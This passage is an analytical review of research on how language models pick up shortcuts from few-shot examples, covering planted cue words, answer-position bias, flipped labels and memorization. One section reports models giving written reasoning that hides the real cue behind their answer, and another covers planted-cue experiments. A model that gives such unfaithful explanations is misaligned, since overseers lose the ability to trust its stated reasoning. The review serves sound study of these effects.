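After one problem that the formula cannot solve, called an extinction problem, people rely on the formula less, but only somewhat. In 1942, people used the formula in 82% of their answers to the critical problems before the extinction problem and in 64% after it. In Crooks and McNeil's group with ten practice problems, the share of students who used the simpler method on both critical problems rose from 0% to 60%. Part of that increase may have come from spending longer on the task, because the share also rose from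 76% to 95% among students who had not practiced.

**Irrelevant examples of equal length test for distraction.** A long prompt may lower a model's accuracy whatever it contains, so an experimenter could mistake distraction for the effect of a learned rule. One control is to replace the CRT examples with the same number of unrelated solved problems of about the same length, such as counting the days between two dates. If accuracy falls as much after these as after the CRT examples, the formula probably did not cause the drop.

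The irrelevant examples should also have answers of the same form. Examples that give only a number may lead a model to answer with only a number when it would otherwise have written out its steps, and it may then make more mistakes. Irrelevant examples with bare numerical answers should produce this format effect too, whereas a few paragraphs from an encyclopedia might not.

**The altered query must still sound natural.** If the wording is odd, a model may fail because it misunderstood the question or treated the change as a mistake. After ten problems in which one thing costs a certain amount "more than" another, a reader who comes to "one of them costs $40" might well assume that "more than" is missing. A model that silently restored those words would give the shortcut answer, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had not read the query.

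The query "A coat and a hat cost $200 together. The hat costs $40. How much is the coat?" is much harder to mistake for a misprint. The experimenter can also ask people what the altered queries mean, or reword some ordinary queries to the same extent without changing their answers. If accuracy falls on the reworded queries too, the new wording is at least partly responsible for the drop.

### A weak test of mental sets

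Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, looked for Luchins's effect in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. A mental set is the tendency to persist with a method that has worked before. They used sums with a missing number. In what they called "complex" problems, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, the solver has to add up the left side and subtract 3 to get 18. In their "shortcut" problems, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the same number appears on both sides, so the solver can cancel it and add 5 and 9 to get 14. The name "shortcut" is a little confusing here, because cancelling is a correct method for those problems.

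There were six problems of each kind. Haq and colleagues gave the models one kind either alone or after the other, and recorded accuracy and the number of steps. They report that the earlier problems generally improved accuracy but didn't change the number of steps.

The complex-first order follows Luchins's critical problems and has the same weakness, which is that the practiced method still gives the right answer. A model that has practiced adding and subtracting can solve 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ? by computing 21 − 7 = 14, although adding 5 and 9 is enough. Persistence with the longer method might show up in the number of steps, but that number had little room to vary. Whichever problems came first, successful answers took one step under ordinary few-shot prompting and three when Haq and colleagues also prompted for a chain of thought. They see the extra steps as a sign of a mental set. A simpler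 explanation is that the models wrote more steps because they were prompted for a chain of thought.

With six problems, each answer changes the score by about 17 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 0.66 on the complex problems when they were given alone and 0.83 when they came after the shortcut problems, a difference of one answer.

The printed answers also contain mistakes. For the complex problem 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + ?, the list gives 11, but the correct answer is 14. It gives 15 for two of the shortcut problems, 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6 and 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, but the correct answers are 16 and 19. Haq and colleagues don't say whether they used this list for scoring. If they did, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored five out of six on the complex problems and four out of six on the shortcut problems, which they write as 0.83 and 0.66.

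GPT-4o got exactly those scores with a chain of thought, both with and without the earlier problems, and no model exceeded either score in any condition. GPT-4o may well have made no mistakes. If so, it scored higher on complex problems than on shortcut problems because of the answer list.

The shortcut-first order could have been a proper test. A model that had learned from six problems to drop the first number on the left and add the other two would answer 14 to 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, where the right answer is 18. Haq and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong answers were of this kind. Scores in this order went up or stayed the same, but with only six problems, a fall in accuracy could easily go unnoticed. A better version would use a corrected answer list and a few hundred sums in this order, and would count the answers that match the shortcut.

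## Which pattern a model picks when several fit

When two rules both fit a set of examples, the examples give no reason to prefer either of them. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this precise. Write I for the intended rule, S for the shortcut and D for the solved examples:

P(I | D) / P(S | D) = [P(I) / P(S)] × [P(D | I) / P(D | S)]

The left side is the posterior odds, which is how many times more probable the intended rule is than the shortcut, given the examples. It equals the prior odds, the same ratio before the examples, times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability the intended rule assigns to the examples' answers divided by the probability the shortcut assigns to them. If both rules predict every answer with certainty, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

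When two methods give the right answer to every example, adding more such examples doesn't make either method more likely to be the right one. Suppose someone thinks, before reading the tennis-ball and computer problems, that following the story is nine times as likely to be the right method as "first number plus the product of the other two". Both methods give 11 and 29, so the odds should still be nine to one afterwards, even after two hundred more problems of the same kind.

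### How a simpler rule can win

The ratio is no longer 1 if one rule is harder to apply. Suppose the intended rule is to judge whether a review is positive, and the shortcut is to check whether it contains a certain word. A model that judges reviews imperfectly might give each correct label a probability of 0.8 when it uses the intended rule, and 1.0 when it uses the shortcut. If the intended rule starts with a probability of 0.7 and the shortcut has the other 0.3, then after ten examples the odds are:

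(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.8 / 1.0)¹⁰ ≈ 2.33 × 0.107 ≈ 0.25

Odds of 0.25 correspond to a probability of 0.25 / 1.25, or about 0.20. The intended rule was more probable than the alternative before the examples and less probable after them, although no example contradicted it.

The table repeats the calculation for a model that can only guess at the intended task (0.5) and for one that is very good at it (0.98).

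| Examples | Intended rule, fit 0.5 | Intended rule, fit 0.8 | Intended rule, fit 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 25 | almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

More examples make the intended rule less likely in every column, but much more slowly for the model that is good at the task. A counterexample has the opposite effect. If the shortcut gives the eleventh example's label a probability of only 0.01, the likelihood ratio for that example is 0.8 / 0.01 = 80. The odds of the intended rule rise from 0.25 to 20, which brings its probability back to about 0.95.

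These numbers are invented, and a network may not compute anything like them. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that in-context learning works as implicit Bayesian inference. Even if they are wrong, the arithmetic is useful because it shows what the examples alone would justify, and experiments can then show where models depart from that.

### Reviews that fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues measured the prior preferences of two GPT-3 models in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023). Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight labeled 1 and eight labeled 0, and two features of the text predicted the labels equally well. In one version, every example labeled 1 was a positive film review and every example labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could refer to either sentiment or topic.

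The two rules gave different labels for every test item. A positive restaurant review, for example, should get a 1 under the sentiment rule and a 0 under the subject rule. Si and colleagues used 1,200 such items for each pair of features and averaged the results over three random sets of examples. With only two labels, every answer agreed with exactly one rule, so a score of 50% meant no preference between the rules.

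They compared davinci, the original GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Besides the reviews, they used toxic and non-toxic comments, pairs of sentences in which the second did or did not follow from the first, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. The percentages below show how often answers followed the first feature in each pair of features, the one the dataset was made for.

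| Two features that both fit the examples | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, or final punctuation mark | 98% | 99% |
| Sentiment, or length of the review | 98% | 99% |
| Sentiment, or film versus restaurant | 56% | 92% |
| Whether a sentence follows, or shared words | 31% | 61% |
| Whether a sentence follows, or genre of the text | 12% | 66% |
| Answer to a question, or its first word | 40% | 80% |
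| Toxicity, or length of the comment | 37% | 46% |

Both models nearly always chose sentiment over punctuation, even though a program can check for an exclamation mark in one line of code. So a language model does not always pick the rule that is simplest for a person to state. Its choice depends on how readily it can use a feature, and these models had evidently learned a great deal about sentiment in training.

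On the pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to go by superficial features, while text-davinci-002 tended to go by meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training had exposed the newer model to similar tasks. In the formula, that training would have changed the prior odds but not the examples.

They then tried to shift the preference in four ways:

- They changed half of the examples so that the two features disagreed and the labels followed the one they wanted.
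- They replaced 1 and 0 with meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long".
- They put an instruction at the start of the prompt.
- They added an explanation to each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1."

The next table gives the share of text-davinci-002's answers that followed the other feature instead of sentiment.

| Feature to use instead of sentiment | No help | Changed examples | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
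|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film versus restaurant | 8% | 99% | over 99% | 99% | 74% |
| Length of the review | 1% | 24% | 72% | 19% | 57% |
| Final punctuation mark | 1% | 2% | 3% | about 15% | about 50% |

The first row is roughly what the formula predicts. The model strongly preferred sentiment but changed its rule when eight examples contradicted it. In the punctuation row, eight of the 16 examples also ruled out sentiment, yet 98% of the answers still followed it. A Bayesian reasoner would behave like this only if it had considered the punctuation rule almost impossible from the start. Alternatively, the model may have been barely able to use punctuation as a feature. Si and colleagues suspect this of the shared-words feature, and most of their attempts to steer the model toward that feature also failed.

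Averaged over all tasks, every method increased text-davinci-002's use of the alternative features, by 21 to 34 percentage points. For the original GPT-3, instructions lowered that use by 2.4 points, while changing the examples raised it by 18.6 points. Adding counterexamples is therefore a sensible precaution against shortcuts, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid them.

### Planted words, sentences and styles

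Superficial cues can mislead a model even when the intended task is as easy as judging sentiment, though the GPT-3 results might suggest otherwise. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues described earlier, one planted word lowered GPT2-large's accuracy on film reviews to well below chance.

The main tests used four examples per prompt and six models, two from the GPT-2 family and four from Meta's OPT family, with up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The planted shortcuts were single words, letters, symbols and the sentence "This is a shortcut." The sentence usually lowered scores more than a word did. On one set of film reviews, OPT-13B scored 96% with ordinary examples. A planted word lowered that score by 21 points and the planted sentence by 34.

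Tang and colleagues also tested whether the cue hurt accuracy simply by making the text strange. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points in nearly every case when they planted the cue only in the examples, and by less than 4 points when they planted it only in the test reviews. The large drops appeared only when the cue was in both places, which is good evidence that the models had learned to connect it with a label.

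Writing style, a more natural cue, also affected predictions. When the examples with one label were written in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, accuracy fell noticeably on reviews in that style that deserved the other label. Style matters more in practice than the sentence "This is a shortcut." because a user could easily collect examples whose style happens to match their labels and never notice.

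Cues at the end of a review had the strongest effect, and cues at random positions had the weakest. This may partly explain why the planted words worked and the words in the GPT-3 study didn't. Si and colleagues left "food" or "nice" wherever the reviewer had written it, while Tang and colleagues put their cue right before the label. Position can't be the whole explanation, because the final punctuation mark also comes right before the label and the GPT-3 models didn't use it. The studies also used different models and different cues, and a sentence about shortcuts is much more conspicuous in a review than a period.

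Two further results fit the Bayesian illustration badly. In the illustration, the shortcut gains with every example, but the drop generally became smaller as Tang and colleagues went from two examples to eight. The drop was also larger when only one of eight examples contained the cue than when all four examples with the chosen label did. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that models are remarkably good at spotting shortcuts, which may be true but doesn't explain why one instance should have more effect than four. These small models weren't simply adding up evidence for each rule.

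### When the answer is always A

The order of the answers can also provide a shortcut. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) adapts a well-known experiment with infants. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy in box A, and the baby finds it there each time. The experimenter then hides it in box B while the baby watches, and the baby still reaches for A. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error, and most infants stop making it at about 12 months.

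In the version for language models, every example is a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A, but the correct answer to the query is B. Han and colleagues cut each question down to two options. They tested the models on mathematics (MathQA), common sense (CommonsenseQA), working out what a word in a sentence refers to (Winogrande) and school science (SciQ), with 3, 5, 10 or 25 examples. For comparison, they also used ordinary prompts, in which the correct option varied. The table gives the accuracy of the four models with 25 examples, first for ordinary prompts and then for prompts where the answer was always A.

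| Questions | Llama3-8b | Llama3-70b | Qwen1.5-7b | Qwen1.5-72b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | 36% → 6% | 28% → 24% | 86% → 92% | 50% → 28% |
| CommonsenseQA | 92% → 62% | 92% → 90% | 98% → 96% | 94% → 92% |
| Winogrande | 50% → 28% | 86% → 78% | 98% → 96% | 82% → 82% |
| SciQ | 96% → 90% | 100% → 100% | 96% → 94% | 92% → 94% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of 83.3%, is the relative fall in Llama3-8b's accuracy on MathQA from 36% to 6%, or 30 percentage points. Every accuracy in the paper's main results is an even number, which suggests 50 questions in each condition. A two-point change would then be a single answer, so most of the small differences in the table are not meaningful.

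The large ones are harder to dismiss. With only two options, a score of 6% means that Llama3-8b picked A almost every time.

The mathematics results need careful interpretation, though, because both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing even with ordinary examples. Llama3-8b got 36% right and Llama3-70b got 28%, so something was probably already pulling them towards the wrong option before Han and colleagues introduced the pattern. In a separate run in which Llama3-8b had to explain its answers, it scored 48% without any examples, no better than guessing. If a model can't solve a problem and the last 25 answers were all A, A is a reasonable guess. The left-hand column of the illustration shows this case, where the intended rule fits no better than chance and the shortcut wins after a few examples.

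CommonsenseQA gives better evidence of a real failure, because Llama3-8b could answer the questions. It got 92% right with ordinary examples but only 62% after 25 examples whose answers were all A. With three examples, accuracy fell less, from 86% to 74%. On SciQ, where all four models were nearly perfect, the pattern made little difference.

One model seemed to benefit from the misleading examples. Qwen1.5-7b's accuracy on MathQA rose from 64% to 88% with three examples whose answer was A, although the correct answer to the query was B. Han and colleagues attribute this to a built-in bias between the two letters. They renamed the options without changing the mathematics, so that the examples always had C and the query had D. The model's accuracy with 25 examples then fell by 34% in relative terms, and with E and F it fell by 41%. A test that used only A and B would therefore have wrongly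 suggested that this model resisted the pattern.

In another variation, the questions had five options and the prompt had 80 examples. A, B, C and D were each the answer to twenty examples, while the answer to the query was always E. Both Llama3 models did worse than with a balanced set of examples. This time none of the four letters was more common than the others, so the models seem to have learned that E was unlikely.

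Han and colleagues also gave people the two-option mathematics questions, and report that the pattern made almost no difference. But they tested only four people, all mathematics students, two of whom saw ordinary problems. That is far too few to show that people resist such patterns, especially since the students in the water-jar experiments often failed to.

### Explanations that leave out the pattern

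Asking a model to explain its answer might stop it from repeating the examples' letter, because it would have to work on the problem before choosing. Explanations helped Llama3-8b somewhat, raising its accuracy on the mathematics questions from 6% to 18% after 25 examples with the answer A, and from 22% to 36% after three. But both improved scores are still well below the 48% it got with explanations and no examples.

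In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in their few-shot examples so that the answer was always (A), then gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions with other correct answers. Both models chose (A) more often. Their written reasoning supported the wrong option with arguments about its content and almost never mentioned that the example answers had all been (A).

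This makes a chain of thought an unreliable way to find out whether a model has taken a shortcut. If a model answers B − A − 2C on a water-jar problem, its working shows the formula, but if it picks (A) because of the earlier answers, its working may contain only a plausible argument about the question. The altered query reveals the shortcut even when the explanation doesn't mention it.

Some newer models do mention the pattern. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) tested 13 models, including several reasoning models from 2025, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions made of random words. The four options were also random words, and one was randomly chosen as "correct", so a model should get about 25% right by chance. Before each question came five similar examples, whose correct options were all in the same position as that question's correct option.

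| Model | Average accuracy on nonsense questions |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 95% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 44% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 40% |

In its written reasoning, gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, referred directly to the answers to the earlier questions. Qwen3-8B did not, although its score shows that the examples influenced it too. A nonsense question gives a model little else to write about, so this doesn't show that gpt-oss-20b would refer to the earlier answers as readily when the question makes sense.

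The position was the only useful information in the prompt, and a person who noticed it would use it too, so a high score here isn't a mistake. The experiment shows that these models can pick up the pattern from five examples, but it can't show whether the pattern would override something they know, because the query always followed the pattern.

Nowak and colleagues get closer to that with real questions. On CommonsenseQA, now with five options, they again put the correct answers of the examples and the query in the same position, and averaged the scores over all five positions. Nemotron-3-Nano's score rose from 64% with the options in their original order to 89% with the pattern, gpt-oss-20b's from 74% to 84%, and Qwen3-14B's only from 84% to 87%. Some models evidently used the position even when the question had a sensible answer. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of academic questions with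 up to ten options, 12 of the 13 models scored slightly or considerably lower with the pattern than with the original order.

Nowak and colleagues weakened the cue by replacing the letters with identical dashes and having the models write out the chosen option in full. On the nonsense questions, the average score then fell to 54% for gpt-oss-20b and 36% for Qwen3-14B. Most models scored close to 25%.

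Of the findings in this section, sensitivity to answer position has the best support from recent models. The evidence about sentiment, punctuation and planted words comes from models available by early 2023. However, the 2026 position tests did not include a query that breaks the pattern, which is what made the A-not-B test informative.

### Larger models and planted cues

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely on planted cues more than smaller ones, and many later papers repeat this claim. Their results only partly support it. The table gives the average drop in accuracy for the OPT models over the four classification datasets, calculated from those results.

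| Model | Accuracy with ordinary examples | Fall with planted word | Fall with planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84% | 9 points | 30 points |
| OPT-2.7B | 83% | 5 points | 31 points |
| OPT-6.7B | 87% | 9 points | 30 points |
| OPT-13B | 90% | 19 points | 33 points |

Only the largest model stands out when the examples contain a planted word. Size makes hardly any difference with a planted sentence, and OPT-13B even lost the least accuracy on the product reviews. It also started from the highest accuracy, so it still got about 57% right on average after the sentence was planted, slightly more than the smallest model's 55%.

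The comparison between the two GPT-2 models is weaker still. With a planted word, GPT2-large lost 34 points of accuracy on average, while the smaller GPT2-base lost only 1. But GPT2-base scored between 50% and 52% with ordinary examples, about what guessing would give, so it had little accuracy to lose. The cue may have barely affected it only because it learned nothing from the examples.

Tang and colleagues report the same trend for a second kind of task, in which the model had to extract a film director's name or a departure date from a sentence, but their OPT results on this task show the opposite trend. When they marked the director's name with a word in the examples and then put the same word around an actor's name in the query, OPT-1.3B lost 16 points and OPT-13B lost 7.

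Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, also conclude that larger models use shortcuts more, but their cues were in the queries rather than the examples. The models had presumably learned the corresponding shortcuts in training. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not imply "The actor encouraged the lawyer", but the two sentences share all their important words, so a model that relies on shared words will get it wrong.

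The next table gives accuracy on items where the two sentences share words but the second does not follow from the first. The few-shot examples were three ordinary items chosen at random.

| Prompt | LLaMA2-Chat-7B | LLaMA2-Chat-13B | LLaMA2-Chat-70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 40% | 42% | 41% | 100% |
| Three examples | 75% | 49% | 4% | 99% |
| Three examples with written steps | 35% | 51% | 66% | 100% |

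Among the three LLaMA2 models, the effect of size depended on the format of the prompt. Without examples, all three did equally badly. With three examples, the largest did by far the worst, but when the examples included written steps, it did best. GPT-4 did well in every condition.

LLaMA2-Chat-70B got only 4% right on items in which the words overlapped but the second sentence did not follow, even though the three examples contained no planted pattern. It got 100% right when the words overlapped and the second sentence did follow, so it was answering "yes, it follows" to practically everything with overlapping words. It did not say yes to every item, since it got 58% right on ordinary items with three possible answers, where a constant answer would give about 33%. The examples seem to have strengthened a shortcut that the model already had. ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% and 0% on the two kinds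 of overlapping items, but only 36% on the ordinary ones, so it may well have been giving one answer to everything.

Han and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about size. With 25 examples, their two large models lost an average of 8.7% of their accuracy, and the two small ones lost 20.8%. The whole difference comes from the Llama3 pair. In the Qwen1.5 pair, the larger model lost about 11% and the smaller one lost nothing on average. The smaller model avoided a loss only because of its bias toward the letter B.

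They also found that the pattern hurt Llama2-70b's performance much more than that of Llama3-70b, which is the same size, or the far smaller Llama3-8b. Meta had trained the Llama3 models on more and better data. Training therefore seems to matter at least as much as size, and it is easy to confuse their effects when comparing models from different years or developers.

The results in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) agree with Han and colleagues. After examples whose answers favored one letter, models of every size lost accuracy on computer-science questions, and smaller models lost more. The nonsense questions show no clear trend with model size. Qwen3-14B used the position more than Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-30B-A3B used it less than both, with an average of 54%. Gemma-3-27b used it less than Gemma-3-12b.

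These results may conflict less than they seem to. A larger model is probably better at detecting a cue, so it can use the shortcut more easily, but it is also better at the task itself, so it can more often answer without the shortcut. In the Bayesian illustration, the first effect raises the prior probability of the shortcut, and the second improves the fit of the intended rule. GPT2-base could neither classify reviews nor use the planted word, while OPT-13B could do both. The common-sense and science questions were easy for Llama3-70b, and a run of A's hardly affected its answers. If both effects are real, reliance on planted cues could rise with ability and then fall, and the turning point would depend on how hard the task is.

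That remains a guess, because none of these experiments varied the two effects separately. An experimenter could do so by choosing queries for each model that it reliably solves without examples, then comparing how often the planted cue changes the models' answers. If a larger model still followed the cue more often, it would be doing so on queries it could have solved without the cue.

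## Recognising a known task or learning a new rule

Many of these experiments used tasks that the models could already do, such as judging whether a film review is positive, so the examples may only show the model which task to do. Pan, Gao and colleagues call this task recognition in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023). The model identifies a familiar task from the examples and then relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, the model learns from the examples a relation between inputs and outputs that it did not already know.

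The hope that few-shot examples teach a model to reason and the worry that they teach only a pattern that fits both assume task learning. If a model could only recognize tasks, examples could teach it neither the intended rule nor an unfamiliar formula, and it would keep using the methods and shortcuts it learned in training.

To test whether a model is recognising a known task or learning a new rule, researchers change the labels on the examples. Suppose a prompt contains the reviews "A moving film" and "A dull film", and the query is "A wonderful film".

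| Labels in the prompt | "A moving film" | "A dull film" | Answer from task recognition alone | Answer from the examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Random | either | either | positive | a guess |
| Flipped | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Abstract | 0 | 1 | a guess | 0 |

Correct labels can't distinguish the two, because both give the right answer.

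### Random, flipped and abstract labels

The first results suggested that models learn very little from the labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples with random labels. Compared with correct labels, this cost them between 0 and 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. The examples still helped, even though their labels were useless. (The paper's "12 models" are six language models, each used in two ways.)

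Other parts of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the texts with unrelated sentences, most of the models they tested lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that had to produce the label lost 5 to 16 points. So the examples seemed to supply the kind of text and the set of possible answers, and the model's training seemed to supply the rest.

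A team mostly at Google then tested reversed labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). When the team reversed every label in a prompt with 16 examples per class, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the true labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The model therefore followed the reversed labels in more than three quarters of its answers. A model that only recognized the task would have stayed near 90%.

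The original GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. The Google team concluded that models gain the ability to override what they learned in training as they get larger. This reasoning is partly circular, since the team counted even the largest GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, as "small" because it behaved like the small models. Google's PaLM models are better evidence because they differ only in size and showed the same trend.

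Instruction training made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but the instruction-trained versions never followed flipped labels more often than chance. This is hard to call a failure, because a reader who sees "A moving film: negative" may reasonably suspect a mistake in the examples, and a model that ignores the label may be more useful.

Abstract labels such as 0 and 1 largely avoid this conflict, because training gives a model little reason to link either number to a positive review. The number 0 does lean slightly towards "negative", so Pan and colleagues reassigned the numbers for every prompt. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with numbers as with the real labels, on average over 16 datasets. Small models mostly did worse with numbers than with real labels assigned at random. Random labels gave about the same score at every model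 size and number of examples. This suggests that task recognition appears even in small models given few examples and then stops improving, while task learning improves with model size and the number of examples.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that during training, a model's ability to recognise a known task competes with its ability to learn a new rule, and that models with more of this competition were worse at in-context learning.

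However, learning that 0 means "positive" is a modest kind of task learning, because the model could already tell positive reviews from negative ones and only had to learn new names for them. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might do this by mapping the examples back to concepts from its training, which they say one could consider "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". The same is true of flipped labels.

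### Messages that no model had seen

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test with a more sensitive measure. They recorded the probability a model gave to the correct label, as well as whether that label ranked first. For LLaMA-2-70B on film reviews, the average log likelihood of the correct label was 0.51 higher with correct examples than with random ones. Assuming natural logarithms, this makes the correct label about e^0.51 ≈ 1.7 times as probable. Accuracy often changed much less than probability did.

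They also used as many examples as the prompt could hold, and random labels did more damage as the number of examples grew. Min and colleagues had mostly stopped at 16 examples, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters. The small average drops in performance they found are therefore compatible with larger models learning a good deal from labels.

Kossen and colleagues then made a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than chance, and the LLaMA-2 models improved with more examples. A model may well have learned in training that people have different writing styles, but it must have learned these two people's styles from the examples.

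This is good evidence of task learning, but not of reasoning. A model can do this task using any habit that identifies a writer, such as a favorite greeting. The experiment shows that a model can learn something new, but it doesn't show whether the model tends to learn a deeper rule rather than a superficial one.

Two further experiments show limits to what the models learned from labels. With flipped labels, the models gave the reversed answers well above chance, but they stayed less certain than with normal labels, and the improvement had leveled off by the time the prompt was full. When the labels changed from normal to flipped halfway through the prompt, or the other way around, the models favored whichever kind came last, even after equal numbers of both. The Bayesian formula in the previous section gives the same result whatever order the examples come in, so the models were not simply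 combining the evidence as that formula does.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) also give a theoretical argument that in-context learning is mostly recognition. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* proves that if a model's training text is a mixture of many tasks, examples in a prompt can teach it one of them efficiently. The paper concludes that in this setting the model identifies the task more than it learns it, which follows from assuming that the task was already in the mixture. Whether that assumption holds for the private messages depends on how broadly the task is described. The training text did not include the task of telling these two people apart, but it may have included the broader task of finding what distinguishes two groups of texts. With a broad enough description, almost all learning counts as recognition, so the distinction is useful only when an experimenter states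 what the model could do before it was given the examples.

### Examples can bring back training data

Examples may also raise a score by helping a model recall test items it saw in training. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, tested this with GPT-4 and four public datasets. They cut each text in two, gave GPT-4 the first part and the label, and asked it to write the second part. The examples were other texts from the same dataset, with both parts included. They counted a text as memorized if GPT-4's continuation was identical or nearly so to the original.

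| Number of examples | Share of texts counted as memorized, lowest to highest dataset |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% to 16.5% |
| 25 or 50 | 18% to 63.5% |
| 100 or 200 | 24% to 75% |

The labels on the examples made little difference on three of the datasets. The texts alone were enough to bring back the others.

This confounds the comparison between prompts with and without examples. Suppose a model gets 60% of a dataset's questions right without examples and 80% with them. The examples may have taught it how to answer such questions, or they may have made the dataset recognizable, so that the model recalled some of the questions and their published answers. Both effects require examples in the prompt, so the comparison can't separate them. Recall may even partly explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' study, since the texts in their examples were genuine.

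Golchin and colleagues found that accuracy rose with memorization on three datasets, with correlations between 0.88 and 1.00. On the fourth, RTE, examples prompted less recall of memorized text and did not improve accuracy, and the correlation was −0.30. But each correlation rests on only five prompt sizes, and accuracy and recall could both rise with the number of examples without one causing the other. GPT-4 was also more accurate on the texts it had memorized, though these may have been easier.

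Some of what was counted as memory may itself be in-context learning. One of the study's illustrations, from the sentence-pair dataset WNLI, begins "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful." The label indicates that the second sentence follows from the first, and GPT-4 correctly continues "Pete is very successful." After a few similar pairs, a model could write this without having seen it before, by copying the end of the first sentence and replacing "he" with the right name. WNLI also had the highest share counted as memory, 75%. The prompts without examples in the table also had no instruction, so GPT-4 had little to indicate what it should do with half a text. The increase from about 15% to 75% therefore probably overstates how much the examples helped it remember.

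Memorization is still a confound for any public dataset, and it is easiest to avoid by using material that a model can't have stored. A useful control on public data would be to show the examples without their labels. The model should recall about as much memorized text, but it can't learn from these examples how inputs and labels go together. Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorizing the training text but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

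### Nine synthetic tasks

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, used computer-generated data, mostly strings of symbols with hardly any natural language. The study covers nine tasks and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. Each prompt contained between 0 and 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. In eight of the tasks the answer is yes or no, so guessing scores about 50%. De Wynter also gave 5% of the items a wrong label, so that a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score 95%, and a higher score would be a sign of memorization.

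The table shows the average accuracy over the models for whichever type of prompt did best. It also shows the best result from three older kinds of machine learning, where de Wynter tried them.

| What the model has to work out | Best average | Examples used | Older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 50 | 87% |
| Does the path visit every point of the graph once? | 89% | 100 | – |
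| Is the final balance on a vending machine correct? | 81% | 10 | 84% |
| Does the string have an even number of zeros? | 80% | 100 | 95% |
| Do these moves join two parts of a path through a maze? | 77% | 100 | – |
| Do these operations on a stack give this string? | 73% | 50 | 72% |
| Do these moves lead from the start of a maze to its exit? | 63% | 50 | – |
| Is the second string the first one reversed? | 61% | 100 | 72% |
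| What is the final balance on the vending machine? | 16% | 5 | – |

Accuracy generally rose with more examples, and the best results often needed 50 or 100. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models did about as well as before, given enough examples. This is fairly strong evidence that they were using the examples and not just the instructions.

But results differed widely between similar tasks. A very simple machine can find "abcabb" or check a path through a maze by reading the input once, yet the models scored 94% on the first task and 63% on the second. When the models had to calculate the vending machine's balance instead of checking it, more examples hardly helped.

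The title's question has a formal answer and an empirical one. The formal answer uses a definition adapted from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. A learner f sees examples from a distribution P, meaning that some inputs are more common than others. It has learned the rule if its error on a new dataset E is probably small:

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. De Wynter requires this to hold even if E comes from a different distribution Q. The definition doesn't require a learner to store anything permanently, so in-context learning, in which a network with fixed weights reads its examples from a prompt, can count as learning. Experiments are needed to find out how well a model meets the condition.

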